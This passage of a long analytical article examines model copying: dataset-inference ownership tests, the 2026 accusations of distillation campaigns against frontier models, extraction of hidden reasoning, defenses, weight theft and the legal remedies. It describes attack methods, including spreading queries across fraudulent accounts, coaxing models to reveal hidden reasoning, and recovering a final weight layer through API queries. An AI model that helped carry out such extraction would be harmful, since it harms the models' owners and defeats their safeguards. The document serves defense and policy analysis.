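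These results are odd. If the private and unseen images come from the same distribution, a model that has learned from neither should respond similarly to both, and a sound test should keep false positives near 5%. Something other than learning from the images must have separated the two sets, perhaps a slight mismatch between them or a fault in the component that scores the images. Szyller and colleagues tried training that component on more data and making it larger, but neither change removed the false positives.

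Both groups tested only the classifier version. The encoder version fits a new mixture model to each suspect, so it may avoid the problem. But Dziedzic and colleagues' independent encoders were all trained on different datasets, so their results do not show whether it does.

The test can also miss a copied model. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the victim's own data, but used adversarial training, which replaces each image with a version altered to fool the model. On CIFAR10, the test gave p = 0.15, too high to flag the model as copied. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy from about 92% to 86%.

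### Rivals that share the same web pages

These experiments only weakly support applying dataset inference to frontier models, because Dziedzic and colleagues' independent encoders had not trained on any of the victim's images. Frontier developers all draw heavily on the public web, so a rival that has never copied anything has probably still trained on many of the same pages. Even a perfect test would come out positive for that rival because it did learn from those pages, so the result would not be evidence of copying.

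An owner could run the test only on text that no rival could have obtained, such as answers it paid experts to write. This is the best available fix, but it works only if the text is exclusive. Szyller and colleagues point out that two developers may buy data from the same vendor, which would at least bring back the problem of similar data.

The copy must also have absorbed traces of that private text through the victim's answers. The ImageNet experiments give some support for this, since copies made with house-number pictures and no ImageNet photographs still failed the test. But in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025), a test that recognized an image generator's training pictures did little better than guessing on models distilled from that generator. The paper concludes that an auditor should compare whole distributions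 instead of individual pictures.

### Language models and the missing comparison set

Dziedzic's later papers apply dataset inference to language models, but to settle disputes about training data rather than copied models. Typically, a writer suspects that a company trained a model on their books.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) first showed that tests on single texts were unreliable. One well-known method seemed to identify Wikipedia articles from a model's training data, but the comparison articles all dated from 2023 or later. When both groups came from the same period, the method did about as well as guessing, because it had been detecting when the articles were written.

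Their own method combines 52 weak scores of this kind, most of them based on how predictable the model finds a text. The writer supplies published texts and comparable unpublished ones, such as rejected drafts. On half of the texts, a linear regression learns which scores separate the two groups, and on the other half a t-test compares the combined scores. The researchers repeat this with ten random splits and merge the results:

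p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

They use a threshold of 0.1, which is stricter than it looks, because ten p-values of 0.01 already combine to 0.096.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data (the Pile) is public. With 1,000 texts, the test detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, often with p below 10⁻³⁰. It gave no false positives when neither group of texts had been used in training. But those checks used only 500 texts per group, so they were less likely to detect a small mismatch between the groups.

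A year later, Dziedzic's group found that such mismatches are hard to avoid. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, divided them at random and trained a model on 450 of them. The 2024 test then falsely indicated that the model had also been trained on other posts, with p of 0.002 or less in all five variants. Differences in topic and vocabulary between individual posts were enough to separate the groups.

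Zhao and colleagues generate the comparison texts. They train a language model on the writer's work, give it the beginning of a passage and have it write the rest. The arbitrator then compares the real endings with the generated ones. Because generated text differs slightly from human text, they also train two classifiers to tell the endings apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's scores. If the scores improve the classification significantly, the suspect model was probably trained on the real text.

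On the blog, this gave p = 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for the others. On 16 parts of the Pile, it was right every time at a threshold of 0.05, but narrowly, since the highest p-value for training data was 0.04 and the lowest for unseen data was 0.06. At the 0.1 threshold of the 2024 paper, it would have wrongly identified unseen data as training data for four of the 16.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by using random strings that already occur in the data, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone can generate more strings of the same type, and a model that was not trained on the real string should be no more likely to rank it first than any of the fakes. For example, if the arbitrator mixes each of 50 real strings with 99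 fakes, and one test covers all 50 strings, a real string would rank first by chance about once in every two tests. At least five real strings would rank first by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 tests.

Rossi and colleagues report no false positives on Pythia and on OLMo, another open model with public training data. They found 16,989 usable strings in RefinedWeb, a large web collection, and 293 in the Pile's validation and test sets, which make up about 0.2% of the Pile. This design is the most convincing of the three because the fakes come from the same distribution as the real strings. It suits code and technical forums far better than novels, which rarely contain hashes. A string that appears on several websites is weak evidence that a model was trained on any particular one of them.

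The 2024 method needs the suspect model's loss, which companies rarely reveal, so an arbitrator would have to obtain it. Other researchers have tried to remove this requirement. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's text. The method fine-tunes the suspect on part of the disputed data and measures how much the suspect's answers change, since they change more for data it has already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also proposes a test that doesn't need access to probabilities, but it can fail if the suspect trained on less than half of the disputed texts.

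Pythia and OLMo were trained directly on the texts in question, so these results are weak evidence about a copy trained on a chatbot's answers. Such a copy would learn a particular hash only if the chatbot included it in an answer, so the test with random strings would almost certainly miss the copying.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) is a closer match. It traces parts of a distilled model's answers to its teacher model. If the teacher assigns a step in an answer a much higher probability than the student did before distillation, the method attributes that step to the teacher. The researchers built it to choose better training examples. To use it in a dispute, an owner would need the suspect model as it was before the alleged copying. A rival is unlikely to provide that version, so the owner would probably have access to it only if the rival started from a public model.

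## Copying of frontier models, weight theft and ownership law

In 2026, American AI companies publicly accused Chinese rivals of copying their models. The evidence they described came mostly from records of who had queried the American models, not from tests such as dataset inference on the suspect models.

### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had traced over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based this on IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. The metadata for one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved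 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

TechInformed reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee, and that Google had described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a US policy group.

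A campaign in July targeted the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer, which the company normally hides. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning as visible text, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution.

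The US government made the broadest accusation, in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the dates they gave for DeepSeek can't be right. They wrote that it used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

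The accusers also have a stake in the matter, because the Chinese models compete with theirs and Anthropic cites the campaigns as an argument for export controls on chips. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic's attribution is better supported than OpenAI's because Anthropic named the kinds of records it used, but outsiders cannot check those records.

Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. This warning does not establish whether the distillation accusations are true.

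### A few hundred queries per account

Spread evenly, Anthropic's February figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. The table compares this with the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Moonshot alone | 3.4 million | "hundreds" | 3,400 to 34,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
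| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

These averages are a problem for defenses that track each user separately. B4B, for example, adds more noise as a user's queries fill more of its 4,096 buckets. Even if 670 queries each landed in a different bucket, they would fill only 16% of them, and the noise would be about 0.00002, far too little to spoil a copy. Proof of work has the same weakness. If a chatbot provider used similar methods, any threshold strict enough to stop an account after 670 questions would probably also stop many ordinary customers.

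Campaigns varied widely around this average, however. Moonshot's accounts were busy enough that a per-user limit might have slowed them, while the campaign against OpenAI averaged only four prompts per user over two days.

Providers therefore have to work out which accounts belong together. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. One harmless-looking prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Resellers make detection harder by mixing copying requests with those of unrelated customers, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

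A provider may also see only part of a campaign if the attacker splits queries between the model's developer and several cloud companies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of Claude on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon receives the requests and promises customers not to share them with the developer.

### How much the copying explains

Large copying campaigns do not show that copying made the Chinese models good. CNAS favors government action against distillation but concedes that outsiders cannot isolate the effect of distillation. Outsiders would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this pattern, but so could companies putting limited resources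 into useful skills.

CNAS offers some evidence that copying matters. A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread, and a researcher at Fudan University called on Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not spend so much on copying if it didn't help them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much copying helps.

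CNAS's argument from the volume of data is weaker. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. CNAS writes that even divided among three companies, this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, where the model learned to imitate good solutions. If the tokens were divided equally, each company's share would be only 8 to 21 times as large as DeepSeek's 6.4 billion.

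The companies' shares also differed widely. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length, which is less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to at least 120 billion tokens. On these figures, copying from Claude could have been a major source of training data for MiniMax, but any argument that copying was a major source for DeepSeek has to rely on copying that Anthropic did not count.

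Comparisons over time don't settle the question either. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP, which published these figures, warns that convergence doesn't establish causation and recognizes genuine Chinese engineering gains.

### Hiding the reasoning

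The companies' newest defenses mainly protect the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports "early evidence" that the company cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower version of this claim, in which the reduction applies to "reasoning tokens". Distillers can still train a copy on the final answers, which customers pay for. The figure presumably covers only distillers that Anthropic has noticed.

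*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, gives more detail about the defenses. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains protected reasoning. Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, with false alarms in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Dziedzic and his co-authors suggested a similar charge as an alternative to puzzles.

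Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers of other providers too, so the easiest course for those providers is to do nothing.

许 describes an experiment that tests the effect of hiding a model's reasoning. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point loss is substantial, but the second copy is still useful. Without the model's score before this training, the experiment can show how much the hidden reasoning adds, but not how much copying adds overall.

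OpenAI reported an even larger improvement in November. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI chose the six AI models that carried out the attacks, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). As with B4B, the result is therefore weak evidence about new attacks. OpenAI also bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week.

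The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, a method closer to B4B. They also warn that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

None of these measures stops a company from buying other people's conversations with a model, which it can do without opening an account. Martindale calls such purchases an "elusive vector".

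### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weight file gets a model that performs exactly as well as the original, and the owner can't cut off access by banning an account. The thief can also retrain it to remove refusals to help with, for example, building weapons. Someone who instead trains a copy gets only an approximation, and needs a capable model to start from, along with the skill and computing power to train it. For a company that already has these, copying can be cheaper and less risky than breaking into a rival's systems. Someone without them would gain far more from the file, provided they could afford the hardware to run it.

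Query defenses don't protect a model once its weights are stolen. Account limits, classifiers, puzzles and added noise are all part of the software around the model on the owner's servers, and the thief runs the model without that software. Only something trained into the weights, such as a watermark, is copied with them.

Protecting model weights requires ordinary computer security and controls on employees. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights and described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. Developers have since adopted some of these ideas. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security levels based on RAND's. The same year, Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems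 that hold them.

That last measure works because the files are so large. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and hardly any legitimate work requires sending that much data out of a secure system. An API, however, has to send text to customers all day. At four bytes per token, the text in Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes. The copiers could therefore have moved nearly as much data as a weight thief through what looked like normal customer traffic.

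Better file security therefore does not prevent copying. CNAS writes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting weights, but that distillation bypasses those defenses because it doesn't require access to the weights.

Weight theft would be easier to prove than copying if an investigator could examine the suspect's weight file. Two separately trained models have different weights, so a close match across billions of numbers would be strong evidence of a common origin. The investigator wouldn't need the statistical tests that Dziedzic's group developed to detect copies.

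### Recovering a layer through an API

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed that queries can sometimes recover actual weights. They took advantage of the last step in a language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next:

z = W · g(x)

Here g(x) is a list of h numbers that the model has computed from the prompt x, W is the final layer of weights, with one row for each token, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so each list of scores is very long, but the lists can vary in only h independent directions. The model's internal width, h, was 2,048 or less in the two models the group fully tested. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count these directions to find h, and can then recover W, up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

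The APIs did not return full lists of scores, but the group reconstructed them using features that let customers see some scores and adjust others. They recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI restricted the combination of features that had made the attack cheap. Queries normally copy only a model's behavior, but this method recovers some of its weights. It depends on the model's final step being linear, so it doesn't extend to the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights.

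### Contracts, secrets and sanctions

The simplest legal claim against a copier is breach of contract. Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service prohibit illicit distillation. To win, Anthropic would have to link the defendant to the accounts and probably show that the defendant trained a model on the answers. Account records like those Anthropic describes could establish the link. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that bought the answers from a reseller might not be liable.

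Trade secret law fits weight theft better than it fits copying a model through its outputs. A weight file is valuable because its owner keeps it secret, whereas the provider sells the model's answers to anyone who pays. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. Hidden reasoning would probably be a stronger candidate than ordinary answers, since providers try to conceal it. An owner would also struggle to prove how the outputs contributed to a rival's abilities, as 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026) notes. CNAS says outsiders cannot isolate this effect.

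According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, applies more directly when the copier used fraudulent accounts. Prosecutors would need evidence about the access but not about the quality of the copy. An indictment against people in China would still be hard to enforce.

Copyright gives developers the least protection against a rival that trains on their models' answers. American law requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court refused to let an AI system be registered as the author of a picture. Most chatbot answers therefore probably have no copyright for the developer to enforce. Even if they were copyrighted, the developer would have to show that the rival had unlawfully copied protected expression, and AI companies routinely argue that their own training on other people's writing is lawful.

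Critics call the companies' complaints hypocritical for this reason. Just Security replies that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping the extracted abilities from the Chinese military. The fraud does set the two cases apart, but the article also concedes that American companies may have broken websites' terms of service when they collected training data, which weakens any argument based on terms of service alone.

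In April 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers, according to CNAS. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A bipartisan bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

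The April bill would also create a public list of attackers, for which its standard of evidence matters most. Critics cited in 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They want it to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both changes seem sensible, because otherwise a company could help put a competitor on the list using records nobody else has checked.

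The government can act without a new law by adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security, the February disclosures meet this standard. However, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation as of mid-October 2026.

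Dziedzic's ownership tests could in principle support any of these cases by showing that a suspect model was derived from the owner's. They would require access to the suspect model, which is easy to get when its developer has published the weights, as several of the accused Chinese companies have. But even if shared training data weren't a problem, a positive result wouldn't show who ran the accounts or how much the rival gained.
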